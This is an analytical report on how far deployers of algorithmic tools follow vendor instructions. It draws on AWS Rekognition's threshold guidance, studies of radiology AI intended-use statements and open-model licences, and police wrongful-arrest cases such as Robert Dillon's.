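# Do deployers of algorithmic tools follow the vendor's instructions?

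## What vendors ask of deployers, and what counts as a departure

Algorithmic tools are computer programs that turn data about a person or a situation into a score, a match, an alert or a draft that somebody acts on. Police forces use them to match photographs of unknown suspects against databases of faces. Judges receive scores for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence, hospitals run software that warns of deteriorating patients, and schools use programs to detect cheating in remote exams. All these tools make mistakes. To keep the mistakes from hurting anyone, suppliers usually publish advice on which settings to choose, what data to feed in and when a person has to check the result. The advice protects people only if the organisations using the tools follow it, and the evidence on how often they do is scattered and uneven.

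Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that uses a camera at the self-checkout to estimate whether a shopper looks old enough to buy wine. The company that wrote the software is the vendor, the chain is the deployer, and the shop assistant who asks for identification when the software flags a shopper is the end user. The vendor might tell the chain to flag anyone who looks under 25, rather than under 18, to light the checkouts well, and to test the cameras again whenever a shop moves its checkouts. It might also tell the chain to use the estimates for alcohol sales and never to pick out likely thieves, and to have staff check identification before they refuse a sale. The instructions for use are all the directions of this sort that a vendor gives a deployer, whether in manuals, training material, contracts or labels.

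A vendor can be a government agency. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida runs a face search system called FACES for other agencies. Robert Dillon, who is suing over his arrest after a mistaken face match, states in his *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that FACES held more than 38.5 million images in 2022 and that at least 196 law enforcement agencies had access to it. Here the sheriff's office is the vendor, the other agencies are deployers, and their officers are end users.

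### Five kinds of instruction

The supermarket's instructions concern settings, inputs, purpose, human review and upkeep. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives customers instructions of all five kinds for Rekognition, a product that compares faces. Many appear in AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, a guide to the version current in October 2024.

The main setting is the confidence threshold, the score below which a customer should disregard a match. AWS offers 95 as an example for checking people against identity photographs, and 80 for finding relatives in holiday videos, where poses and lighting vary a lot and few people have a reason to fool the system. AWS leaves the choice to the customer and recommends collecting a representative set of image pairs, labeling each as a match or a non-match, and trying different thresholds until satisfied.

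On inputs, AWS does not support face images too blurry or grainy for a human to recognise, or with large parts of the face hidden. Customers should write a policy on which images they allow. (For a tool that computes a risk score from case files, the equivalent instruction concerns complete and correct records.)

Instructions about purpose define the intended use, which is the task, population and setting for which the vendor designed and tested the tool. In its service terms as of May 2026, AWS bars police departments from using Rekognition's face comparison in criminal investigations, except to help find missing persons. It also warns customers not to base clinical decisions solely on its AI services.

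The same terms require human review by any law enforcement agency. If an identification could lead to action affecting someone's civil liberties, an appropriately trained person must examine the evidence independently and then make the decision. Upkeep includes ongoing training and testing. Agencies must train their staff to operate the system and interpret its results. AWS advises all customers to test Rekognition on their own images and to consider retesting periodically, because a change in the images or the service can change the output. Testing a tool on the deployer's own population is called local validation.

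The service terms are part of a contract and use "must", whereas the guide mostly uses "should" and sometimes only "should consider". An agency that lets untrained staff decide whom to arrest has therefore broken its agreement, while a customer who has never retested Rekognition has ignored good advice. Any count of departures that combines breaches of contract with ignored advice will be hard to interpret.

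A vendor's instructions are separate from the deploying organisation's own policy and from the law. According to Dillon's *First Amended Complaint*, the training materials for FACES (the vendor's instructions) describe it as "an investigative tool only" and call for independent investigation of any match. The police department in Jacksonville Beach, which obtained the warrant for Dillon's arrest, had its own general order describing FACES results as "strictly investigative leads" that do not establish identity. Maine and Montana, among other states, have passed laws restricting police use of face recognition. An officer can comply with one of these sets of rules and violate another, and only some legal systems make it a legal duty to follow a vendor's instructions.

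### Where a safeguard can sit

A vendor that wants customers to avoid weak matches can write a warning in the manual. This is a documentation-only safeguard, which works if someone reads the warning and obeys it. The vendor can also ship the product with a sensible threshold that the customer may change. This is a default, and it protects even customers who never open the manual, until somebody alters it. Or the vendor can write the software so that nobody can set the threshold below a certain number, which is an enforced limit.

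Rekognition has all three. The moratorium on police investigations is in the contract. AWS's *SearchFacesByImage* lists five fields in a customer's request to search a collection of faces with a still image: the collection, the image, the threshold, the maximum number of faces to return and a filter for poor-quality pictures. None of them records the purpose of the search or who will review the result, so the software cannot use the request to distinguish a missing-person inquiry from a burglary case.

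The threshold in that request defaults to 80, but the customer can set it anywhere from 0 to 100. For live video, the software raises any threshold below 80 to 80, according to AWS's *FaceSearchSettings*. That minimum doesn't apply to still images, so a customer could take a frame from the same video and search it at a threshold of zero.

Default settings can also conflict with the vendor's written advice, so a deployer can depart from the instructions by leaving the defaults in place. AWS tells customers not to submit very blurry faces, but its quality filter is off by default. A police force that kept the default threshold of 80% for still images would fall short of the 99% that AWS recommends where highly accurate matches are important.

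In guidance it has since archived, the US Department of Justice advised agencies to use software settings as well as policies to reduce over-reliance on the results. It also advised them to set a minimum similarity threshold that staff could override only in exigent circumstances. This advice came from the government rather than a vendor.

### What a score means, and what a threshold does

Face search software finds the face in a picture, converts it into a list of numbers called a template, and compares that template with others. Each comparison produces a similarity score, which measures how alike the two templates are. Some people call it a confidence score, which can be misleading. The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a consensus report by scientific advisers, warns that these scores can't be read as probabilities or as a "percentage match". Each developer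 picks its own scale. Many use 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, but others use 0 to 19,000 or 2 to 3.

In an invented example, a police force's software compares a probe image, which is a picture of an unknown person, with a database of 300,000 faces. The person is not in the database. At the force's chosen threshold, two different people wrongly pass as the same person once in every 100,000 comparisons, so each search produces an average of three false candidates. If the force raises the threshold until the false match rate falls to 1 in 10 million, the average drops to 0.03, or three false candidates in every hundred searches.

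*Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a general formula for the chance that a search returns at least one false candidate. For a database of N faces and a false match rate FMR, the chance is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, or roughly N × FMR when FMR is much smaller than 1/N. The formula assumes that the software makes N separate comparisons, as most products do. A significant minority work differently, and some of those keep the rate of false candidates steady as the database grows. False match rates also vary between demographic groups, so an average can hide a much higher rate for some people. But it is well established that larger databases generally produce more errors. Earlier experiments reviewed in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) found that identification becomes less accurate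 as databases grow, because a larger database is more likely to contain a strong lookalike.

A vendor could label the looser of the two thresholds 80, 99 or 2.4 without changing this arithmetic. To get from a score to the chance that a candidate is the right person, one also needs to know how often the people the force searches for are in the database. The table continues the invented example and makes the generous assumption that the software always finds anyone who is in the database.

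| False match rate | False candidates per search | Searches with at least one | Candidates who are the right person, if half of those sought are in the database | The same, if one in ten is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 95% | 14% | 3% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.03 | 3% | 94% | 77% |

The same software at the same threshold can be right 94% of the time for one police force and 77% for another, even if both see the same score. A score of 99 therefore does not mean a 99% chance that the two faces belong to the same person. This matters when police seek warrants. Dillon's *First Amended Complaint* describes a warrant application that presented him to a judge as "a 93% match on facial features".

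Many police face searches have no threshold, meaning no minimum similarity score. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) explains that a face search generally has two separate settings, the number of top matches to return and the score a face must reach to be among them. The National Academies found that criminal investigations don't usually use a minimum score. Without one, the system returns the most similar faces, however dissimilar they are, so a "top five" display always shows five. If each face belongs to a different person, at least four are wrong, and all five are wrong if the person sought is not in the database. A vendor's advice about thresholds has no effect on such a search, and the person viewing the results has to judge whether any of the faces match.

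### Departures run both ways

Terms like those AWS sets instruct officers to examine the evidence independently. An officer who arrests a man because the software gave him a score of 99 has broken that instruction. If another officer receives a candidate with the same score but drops him from the inquiry because he has a scar that the suspect in the video lacks, that officer has followed the instruction, even though it meant rejecting the software's output.

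An override is an end user's decision to set aside a tool's output. It counts as a departure only if it goes against what the vendor asked for, and vendors often ask for overrides. Override rates are therefore a poor measure of whether deployers follow instructions. Hospital or court staff who almost never override their software may be checking a good tool carefully, or they may be accepting its output without checking it.

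Reviewers who click through results show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which can reduce a review to a formality. The National Academies point out that the reviewer of a face search may be untrained and working under time pressure, and that operators' ideas of what counts as a "strong" score can bias the comparison. A log entry showing that somebody looked at a match is weak evidence that the person examined it independently.

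The reason for a departure matters too, because different reasons call for different remedies. Sometimes the end user does not know the instruction. Dillon's lawyers allege that a sergeant in the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search and emailed the result to an officer in the neighbouring department without any warning that it was only a lead. If that is right, the officer who built the case on the match was working from someone else's summary, and a caution in a manual or on the search screen would have had to survive the email to reach him. (His own department's general order did carry the caution, at least for FACES.)

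In other cases the user cannot do what the instructions ask. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, set a threshold using good mugshots and then searched with blurred or shrunken pictures, the smallest with about five pixels between the eyes. As quality fell, the fixed threshold still rejected almost everyone who was not in the database, but it recognised fewer than 2% of the people who were. A threshold tuned to each combination of picture quality and database did far better, but an investigator could not set one without knowing the picture quality in advance. The experiment used one family of algorithms and photographs of Black men from a single research collection, so the exact figure may not carry over to other products. Still, advice such as AWS's to try thresholds until satisfied is hard to follow for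 a detective with a few stills from a shop camera, who has no representative set of pictures to try them on. A strict threshold set in advance may discard nearly every true lead.

That loss of leads also gives people a motive to knowingly disregard the advice. A US sheriff's office told Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a threshold when asked whether it followed the one Amazon recommended. More training would help an officer who had never heard of the recommendation, but would do little at an agency that has chosen to get a longer list of candidates.

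### The missing denominator

Most known departures came to light because something went wrong. Dillon's *First Amended Complaint* refers to 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed mistaken face matches. Those arrests could have come from a few hundred careless searches or from hundreds of thousands, so the count doesn't show how often police disregard instructions. Calculating that rate would require the total number of searches and the number in which officers skipped a required step, including those that harmed no one.

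The count is probably too low, since cases can take years to surface. Going by the dates in the complaint, police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021 and the public learned of it in April 2026. Dillon's lawyers also argue that officers failed in the same way in every case, by treating a match as near-certain, getting a witness or a colleague to confirm it by eye, and making an arrest without meaningful independent evidence. They may well be right about those cases. But a list of wrongful arrests leaves out officers who did all of this and happened to arrest the guilty person, as well as officers who checked the match properly and left an innocent person alone. The list can therefore establish that departures happen and how they do damage, but not whether they are typical.

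Deployers could fill the gap. AWS advises customers to monitor compliance with their image policies by periodically sampling inputs at random, which would capture uneventful searches as well as disastrous ones. In its service terms, AWS requires law enforcement agencies to tell the public how they use face recognition and what safeguards they have, but it leaves the content to each agency's reasonable discretion and does not ask for figures.

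## Studies of the instructions themselves: are they clear enough to follow?

A deployer accused of ignoring a vendor's instructions can reply that they were vague, left out the important part, or allowed less than the vendor's marketing promised. Researchers have tested this reply by collecting the documents and checking their contents. Such studies show what deployers could have known but not what they did, since a hospital may use its software sensibly despite a poor manual or never open an excellent one.

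### Radiology software in Europe

A vendor that wants to sell image-analysis software to hospitals in the European Union has to write an intended use statement, which defines what the product is for and determines what clinical evidence the vendor must supply. *How AI should be used in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of these statements. The researchers started from AIforRadiology.com, an online catalogue of AI products approved for sale in the EU. In March 2022 they asked all 87 vendors in the catalogue to submit or verify statements for 191 products, and by late September they had added 12 new products. They received nothing for 46 of the 203. After they removed discontinued products and duplicates (one company used the same statement for 15 products), 139 statements remained.

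The EU's definition of intended use doesn't list what a statement must contain, so the researchers took six elements from international technical standards.

| Element | What it tells a hospital | Statements that included it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating principle | What goes in, what comes out and how to use the output | 116 (83%) |
| Part of the body | Which scans the software can read | 115 (83%) |
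| Medical indication | Which conditions it looks for | 89 (64%) |
| User | Who may use it, and with what training | 81 (58%) |
| Patient population | Which ages and states of health it suits | 29 (21%) |
| Use environment | Whether it suits screening, emergency care or another setting | 24 (17%) |

Only seven statements had all six elements, and 78 had three or fewer. The researchers scored generously, giving credit for an element even if the vendor had not stated it entirely clearly. The EU's current, tighter device rules had made no obvious difference. By the study's counts, products approved under them averaged 3.3 of the six elements, the same as products approved under the previous rules.

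One vendor's entire statement of intended use described its product as "artificial intelligence software for prioritization of radiographs and emphasis of abnormalities". A hospital could not learn from this whether the software is for chests or wrists, which abnormalities it detects, whether it works on children, or whether it is safe to rely on in an emergency department. If the software missed a fracture in a six-year-old, nobody could tell from the statement whether the hospital had departed from the intended use. Another vendor limited its product to patients whose lives are not in danger and decisions that are not urgent, so an emergency department that read the statement would know not to use the product.

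The researchers judged that 13 of the 56 statements containing warnings or other disclaimers contradicted the vendor's own claims. For example, the vendor of a chest X-ray tool wrote that the tool lists suspected findings and locates them on the image, but also that nobody should use it as a diagnostic device or to help plan a patient's care. Those seem to be the only uses a radiologist would have for a list of suspected findings.

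Van Leeuwen and colleagues warn that omissions and vague wording increase the risk that hospitals will use these products wrongly or outside their approved purpose. They cite a letter that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent to healthcare providers in April 2022, after it emerged that some were not using AI tools for stroke triage as intended. The letter is evidence that some providers misused the tools, but not that unclear statements caused the misuse.

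The statement is also only part of what a hospital receives. Some vendors may have sent the researchers a shortened version, and a full manual could contain much of the missing information. The 132 incomplete statements don't prove that 132 products lacked adequate instructions, but someone who relied on the statement alone would usually not know which patients the product was for.

### Labels in the United States and Japan

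American labels have a similar gap. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined the official indications for 948 AI devices on the FDA's list in November 2024 and found that 565 (60%) gave no patient age. Federal labelling rules for devices, unlike those for drugs, contain no instructions about age. The labels of another 102 devices covered all ages or mentioned adults and children in general terms, but none of these listed a registered clinical trial that a doctor could check to see whether any children had taken part.

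A hospital that looked for the missing information in the published evidence would often not find it. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found a reported clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices, and information on age groups for only 117. The *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that the package inserts of products approved in Japan lacked demographic breakdowns and detailed validation conditions. It considered only the inserts, so vendors may have published more elsewhere.

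For a short time, US rules required much more information about some tools. From January 2025, certified health record software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to show users 31 facts about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included its intended use and population, its known risks and how well it performs. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the requirement to a nutrition label. In October 2026 the federal health technology office, ONC, issued a final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), which takes effect around the turn of the year. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule eliminates these labels.

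When the agency proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. This is a fair challenge to the assumption that better labels lead to safer use. But the requirement had been in force for little more than a year, which is little time to demonstrate a benefit, and without the labels there is no chance to find out whether they help.

### Instructions and disclaimers

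A deployer can follow the instruction "Do not act on a match below 95" because it names a condition and a behaviour. A manager can train staff to follow it, and an auditor can check the logs for breaches. "Use discretion" is a disclaimer, since no log could show that somebody had broken it and its main effect is to move responsibility for a bad outcome from the vendor to the user.

A lot of real wording falls in between. AWS requires an "appropriately trained" reviewer but doesn't specify how much training is needed. Florida's FACES training material calls for independent investigation, which is definite enough to follow. At the other extreme, seven of the contradictory radiology statements told users to act according to the standard of care, in effect to do what they would have done without the software. The disclaimers that a face recognition vendor gave the pharmacy chain Rite Aid were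 also of little practical help to its staff.

Vendors have reasons to prefer disclaimers. *AI in imaging* (Hill, 2024) explains that the amount of performance data a medical device regulator requires depends on what the vendor claims. Regulators count websites and social media posts as part of a product's labelling. A vendor that advertises a list of suspected findings and then denies that the product aids diagnosis may be trying to attract radiologists without producing the evidence required for a diagnostic device, though Hill doesn't accuse anyone of this. Disclaimers may also help vendors in court. Van Leeuwen and colleagues note that radiologists may be liable if misuse of a product harms a patient, so a vendor gains from wording that leaves every decision to the clinician. Precise limits can also reduce sales, since a vendor that rules out use on children presumably loses children's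 hospitals as customers.

Some of the vagueness has a more innocent explanation, which is that no single threshold for a face search suits every deployer. Amazon's own advice on the number has varied. A vendor can still tell deployers how to test for their own threshold, as AWS does. A police force can probably run such tests, though a lone detective may not be able to.

### Model cards, usage policies and licences

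Developers of general AI models also publish instructions. Many release their models on Hugging Face, a website where other developers can download them. A model there may come with a model card (a page that describes it), a licence, and an acceptable use policy that lists forbidden uses. A company that builds an application on the model is both the model's deployer and the application's vendor. If it doesn't pass on a limit on use, its customers may never learn of that limit.

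The share of model cards that state such limits depends heavily on which models one counts. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, had four people read the cards of the 500 most downloaded models for sentiment analysis, which sorts text into positive, negative and neutral. They found that 96% gave no information about bias, risks or limitations. But the top 100 models accounted for more than 99.99% of downloads, so most of these cards belonged to models that hardly anyone used. (About 88% of model authors also overstated their models' performance, which is a problem for anyone who trusts the card.)

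Model cards look better in two other samples. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that roughly 60% of 100 varied cards listed out-of-scope uses, although developers rarely described limitations in depth. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that 12 of 18 popular cards explicitly covered intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. But *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), an automated check of 97,940 models, calculated an average score of under 20% for model-card content. The software may have missed limits that developers described in ordinary prose.

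*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the best guide to the models that people actually use. Of the 500 most downloaded open models in January 2026, 498 had a model card and 376 had some safety-specific content, but only 106 referred to an acceptable use policy. The amount of safety-related wording varied by developer (Meta and Google wrote more than most) and was unrelated to the number of downloads. Much of it was of little practical use because developers often warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how they had tested it or in what conditions its safeguards fail.

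Chae and colleagues also found contradictions. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19% of the 500. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but the model cards and licences don't mention it, and most of the models carry a standard open-source licence that grants broad, unconditional rights. A developer who carefully read both the card and the licence would not learn of the policy's restrictions, and so would have a good excuse for not following them.

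Some developers avoid this problem by writing the restrictions into the licence. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found such licences on 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models, and ordinary open-source licences on 61.5%.

### Whether developers keep the terms

Researchers can use public code to check whether developers pass on the terms of a model's licence. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced popular models into about 136,000 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. They confirmed that each project ran the model, then compared the licences. In 35.5% of the links between a model and a project, the project's licence conflicted with the model's, usually because a permissive licence had replaced one with limits on use. Only 0.4% of projects that used a model with an AI-specific licence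 kept that kind of licence.

The first figure depends on the rules for what counts as a conflict. Under a set of rules from the European Commission, which doesn't cover the use restrictions in AI licences, only 3.2% of the same links had conflicts. More importantly, the study measured whether projects passed on the terms with the software, and a project can drop a clause against military use, for example, without having any military use.

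Developers neglect much easier terms too. An ordinary permissive licence requires little more than keeping its text and the copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that when models came with both, only 5.75% of applications kept the notice. Few people are likely to object strongly to copying a text file, so inattention is a more likely explanation than defiance for many of the lost use restrictions.

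The record is better when developers adapt one model into another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared about 320,000 pairs of original and adapted models and found that the licence stayed the same in 85% of them. Licences that changed tended to become more permissive, even where the original terms may have forbidden that. The original's model card was on average about twice as long as the adapted model's, and the wording of about 30% of adapted models' cards indicated that they were generated automatically.

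None of this shows whether anyone read the terms. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this, with a survey of 50 people who publish models and 95 who build software with them. Among the builders, 37.5% rated documentation as critical when choosing a model, and 34.7% rated the licence as critical. Only about 5% of the invited builders replied. They were reporting what matters to them, and the share who actually read these documents may well be lower.

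The publishers' answers make it less convincing, at least for open models, that bad documentation is meant to keep information from competitors. Almost two-thirds said time pressure often or always kept them from documenting a model fully, while only about 13% said the same of competitive concerns.

Builders who found the documentation inadequate searched other sites, asked other users, ran their own tests or switched to another model. One wrote, "If the uncertainty remains, I avoid using the model for production-like reuse". A hospital has similar options when a vendor offers it software with a one-line statement about radiographs. It can ask the vendor which patients the product is for, test the product on its own scans, or buy something else. Vague instructions are a good excuse for failing to follow them, but a weaker excuse for using the tool without finding out what it was for.

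## Case reports and court files: police facial recognition

Police face searches produce emails, case notes and warrant applications, and lawsuits and public records requests have made some of these public. These records can show in detail how an officer came to ignore a warning, but not how often officers do so.

### Washington County's five candidates

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's Rekognition to compare portraits of the members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, leaving the match threshold at its default of 80. The software wrongly matched 28 members, about 5% of Congress. At the same error rate per comparison, a database of 300,000 faces would have produced a false match for nearly half the members.

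Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong confidence threshold. In a statement that Gizmodo quoted, it said 80% was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but that it guided police to use at least 95%. In early 2019, researchers at the MIT Media Lab reported that Rekognition's facial analysis performed poorly on women of colour. Amazon again pointed to the threshold, but this time it said police should use "our recommended 99% confidence threshold (as documented)" and treat the result as only one element of an investigation.

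That defence works only if police customers use the recommended setting. Gizmodo asked the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, then the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, and a spokesperson replied: "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." The setting Amazon had objected to in the ACLU's test was therefore stricter than its own customer's, since the test discarded matches that scored under 80 and the county's searches discarded none.

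The Washington Post reported in 2019 that deputies saw the five most similar faces for each search, without any scores. They could also search with artists' sketches. Amazon's documentation allowed thresholds below 99 for customers who wanted a larger set of candidates, for instance to find missing people. But a person who knew the county's system told Gizmodo that deputies used it in cases ranging from theft to homicide.

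According to *About-Face*, an analysis by the US watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), Amazon worked with Washington County on the system that ranks candidates however low their scores are. The county was therefore not simply ignoring its vendor. POGO also describes Amazon privately encouraging police customers to use lower thresholds for investigative work while publicly calling for high ones. When this came out in 2019, Amazon first defended the lower thresholds and then went back to opposing them. A deputy trying to follow Amazon's guidance in those months would have found it contradictory.

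Amazon did not treat the county's choice as a breach. The company had threatened to suspend customers who used its services irresponsibly, but a spokesperson told Gizmodo that failing to use the 99% threshold did not count as irresponsible use. Amazon would not say whether it tracked the thresholds its customers chose. The county said Amazon had supplied documentation but had not trained its investigators directly. An analyst in neighbouring Clackamas County wrote that the documentation was "very lacking or wrong".

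The county also had a reasonable case for not using a threshold. One of its slides showed a correct identification with a score of 96.03, which a threshold of 99 would have hidden, though one slide can't show how many wrong faces that threshold would have removed. The office said it never regarded the results as matches and that its policy barred investigators from taking enforcement action on a lead alone. If deputies kept to that policy, the county followed Amazon's advice about human review, though not its advice about the threshold. Gizmodo reported no evidence that the county had abused the software.

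In June 2020 Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition for a year, and in 2021 it extended the suspension until further notice. Its service terms still prohibit police from using the tool in criminal investigations. Amazon therefore stopped arguing about which confidence threshold police should choose and, at least formally, barred this use.

The county's sketches raise a separate problem, because a threshold doesn't help if the search starts from the wrong face. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology described New York detectives who had a poor picture of a man stealing beer. They thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, searched with a photograph of Harrelson, and arrested a man from the list of candidates. Garvie also found that police edited probe images before searching, for example by replacing an open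 mouth with a closed one from someone else's photograph. A high score in such a search means that somebody resembles the actor or the edited picture. Garvie's evidence is about what police departments allowed, so it can't show that the detectives disobeyed a vendor.

### The Washington Post's 23 departments

In January 2025 the Washington Post published the closest thing to a survey of what police do once they have a match. Its reporters identified 75 departments that used face recognition, and 40 of them shared records. Only 23 of these gave enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence before an arrest. Fifteen of the 23 had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

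That is 65% of the departments with usable records, but the reporters could not check the other 52. If none of those made such arrests, the share among all 75 would be 20%. If all of them did, it would be 89%. The departments with the most to hide may have been the least willing to share their files, but departments that write detailed reports may also give reporters more to find.

The 65% is also a share of departments, not arrests. A department that skipped the step once in a thousand cases counts the same as one that always skipped it, and a big city has more chances to skip it than a small town. Still, the investigation has an advantage over a list of lawsuits because it could count an arrest even if the police had the right person.

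Most of the 15 departments broke their own policies, which required officers to corroborate a match. The Post's figures don't show whether the departments also broke their vendors' instructions, because they don't establish what each vendor had told each department. A vendor's terms may well contain a similar rule, as Clearview AI's do, but one would have to check each vendor's terms.

Even so, if officers often disregard their own department's policies, there is little reason to expect them to follow a vendor's instructions more carefully. Officers have presumably at least heard of the policies, and a police chief can discipline them for breaking one.

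### "A 93% match"

Robert Dillon's lawsuit describes in unusual detail how such an arrest can happen, but it gives only his side. He is seeking damages, and his lawyers make many of their claims about the search "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for things they think are true but can't yet prove.

On 2 November 2023 a man tried to coax a girl under 12 out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. According to Dillon's *First Amended Complaint*, an officer used his phone to photograph a screen showing the restaurant's security footage. The photographs showed a low-resolution face, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The police had access to the footage itself, but Dillon's lawyers believe the investigator sent other agencies the photographs, in which glare and distorted colours made a poor image worse.

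A sergeant in the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a facial recognition search and emailed the result. The investigator noted down a "93% match" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, and later included it in his warrant application. The lawyers believe that the sergeant did not report how many other candidates the search had returned, or their scores. That information would have helped even an officer who knew nothing about similarity scores, because a 93 would mean little if the next four candidates had scored 92.

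The investigator had other reasons for doubt. The restaurant's manager had told him that the suspect was a regular customer. When he telephoned Dillon, Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The investigator also asked for licence plate data on Dillon's two vehicles. Cameras in the county had recorded neither on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.

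According to the complaint, none of this appeared in the warrant application. A judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024, police arrested Dillon later that month, and prosecutors dropped the charges in October.

The plate search shows a problem with measuring compliance from paperwork. Pinellas County, which runs the FACES system, tells police to investigate independently. The officer in this case did make an independent check, but he left out the result. An auditor whose checklist asked whether the officer had sought further evidence would have marked him as compliant.

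### Why a line-up does not corroborate a face match

The warrant application did contain a second piece of evidence. In January 2024 another officer showed the restaurant's manager six photographs, first one at a time and then all together. She chose Dillon's and wrote that she was 100% sure. More than two months had passed since the incident, and she had been busy that night and had not heard everything the man said to the girl. The police never showed the girl any photographs.

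The application to the judge said that the manager had chosen the same man as the face recognition search. Dillon's lawyers argue that the manager's choice only repeated the search result. A face search picks out people who look like the person in the probe image. If the real culprit is missing from the results, the top candidate is an innocent person who resembles him. The police then put that person's photograph in a line-up with "fillers", pictures of people known to be innocent who are chosen because they resemble the candidate. The candidate will usually look more like the culprit than the fillers do, because only he was selected for that resemblance. A witness who remembers the culprit's face well may therefore be drawn to the innocent candidate.

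An example with invented numbers shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose the police think there is a 50% chance that their suspect is guilty, and that a witness would pick out a guilty suspect 60% of the time. In an ordinary line-up, an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, and the witness might choose him 10% of the time. An identification would then raise the chance of guilt to 60 / (60 + 10), or 86%. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike that software found among millions of faces, the witness might choose him 45% of the time, and an identification would raise the chance of guilt only to 60 / (60 + 45), or 57%.

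The problem gets worse as face search improves, because a better search of a larger database finds closer lookalikes. It also arises when a police officer confirms the match instead of a witness. According to the complaints in the cases of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland, officers confirmed the match by looking at the pictures. More than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests involved a photo line-up.

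Useful corroboration has to come from something other than the suspect's appearance, such as phone location records, payment records, or older footage of the regular customer. Dillon's lawyers believe the culprit ordered his food through the restaurant's app or website. If so, the order might have led the police to an account in his name.

Few written rules say whether a photo line-up is enough to confirm a face match. Jacksonville Beach's general order told officers to act on the department's "own identity determination and not solely" on the results from FACES. The investigator could argue that he complied, since he had a match and a witness. Dillon's lawyers partly concede this, arguing that an officer could reasonably read the order as allowing a line-up to confirm the match, and that the policy therefore "invited precisely the conduct it was supposed to prevent". This is a strong argument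 against the city, though it may help the investigator, whom they are also suing. The complaint contrasts the order with rules in Detroit and Indiana, which forbid an arrest based only on a face match followed by a photo line-up.

Prosecutors in Jacksonville have also counted witness identifications as corroboration. The sheriff's office there arrested Jalil Richardson, who lived in North Carolina, over a car theft. The State Attorney's Office told Action News Jax that an 85% face match and two eyewitness identifications had been enough for probable cause, the standard of evidence for an arrest. It dropped the case after evidence showed that Richardson had been hundreds of miles away. Jacksonville's sheriff has said that he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as probable cause. Both statements could be sincere, because a hit looks like sufficient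 evidence once police add a line-up.

### Which system produced the score?

We can't tell whether anyone disobeyed a vendor in Dillon's case without knowing who the vendor was, and Dillon's lawyers have changed their account of this. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), the original version of the lawsuit, alleged that the sergeant had run the photographs through FACES, and it named the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office as a defendant along with the police who made the case. The amended version of July 2026 refers only to "an FRT database" (FRT stands for facial recognition technology) and no longer names Pinellas as a defendant. It also describes FACES as one of the systems the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office can access.

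FACES remains the most likely source of the 93%, but news reports don't confirm this. A CBS News report that drew on the lawsuit named FACES. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025) reported that Jacksonville uses FACES and that the system runs algorithms from the company Idemia, citing the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. But an office that uses FACES may also use other software.

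If the score came from another product, the Pinellas instructions did not govern the search, and Jacksonville Beach's general order, which mentions only FACES, did not strictly cover the result. The case would still be an example of police treating a lead as an identification, but it would not be evidence that they had ignored this vendor's instructions.

Even if the sergeant did use FACES, it is unclear whether using the photograph broke an instruction. The training materials warn that low light, awkward poses, low resolution and hidden features make results less reliable. According to the amended complaint, the materials set no numeric threshold for image quality and leave the user to decide whether two faces match. The amended complaint also mentions "probe image quality standards" that Pinellas issues to its partners, but it doesn't quote a minimum. The original complaint accused the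 sergeant of violating the Pinellas guidance on images, while the amended one alleges only that the picture fell short of "recognized standards".

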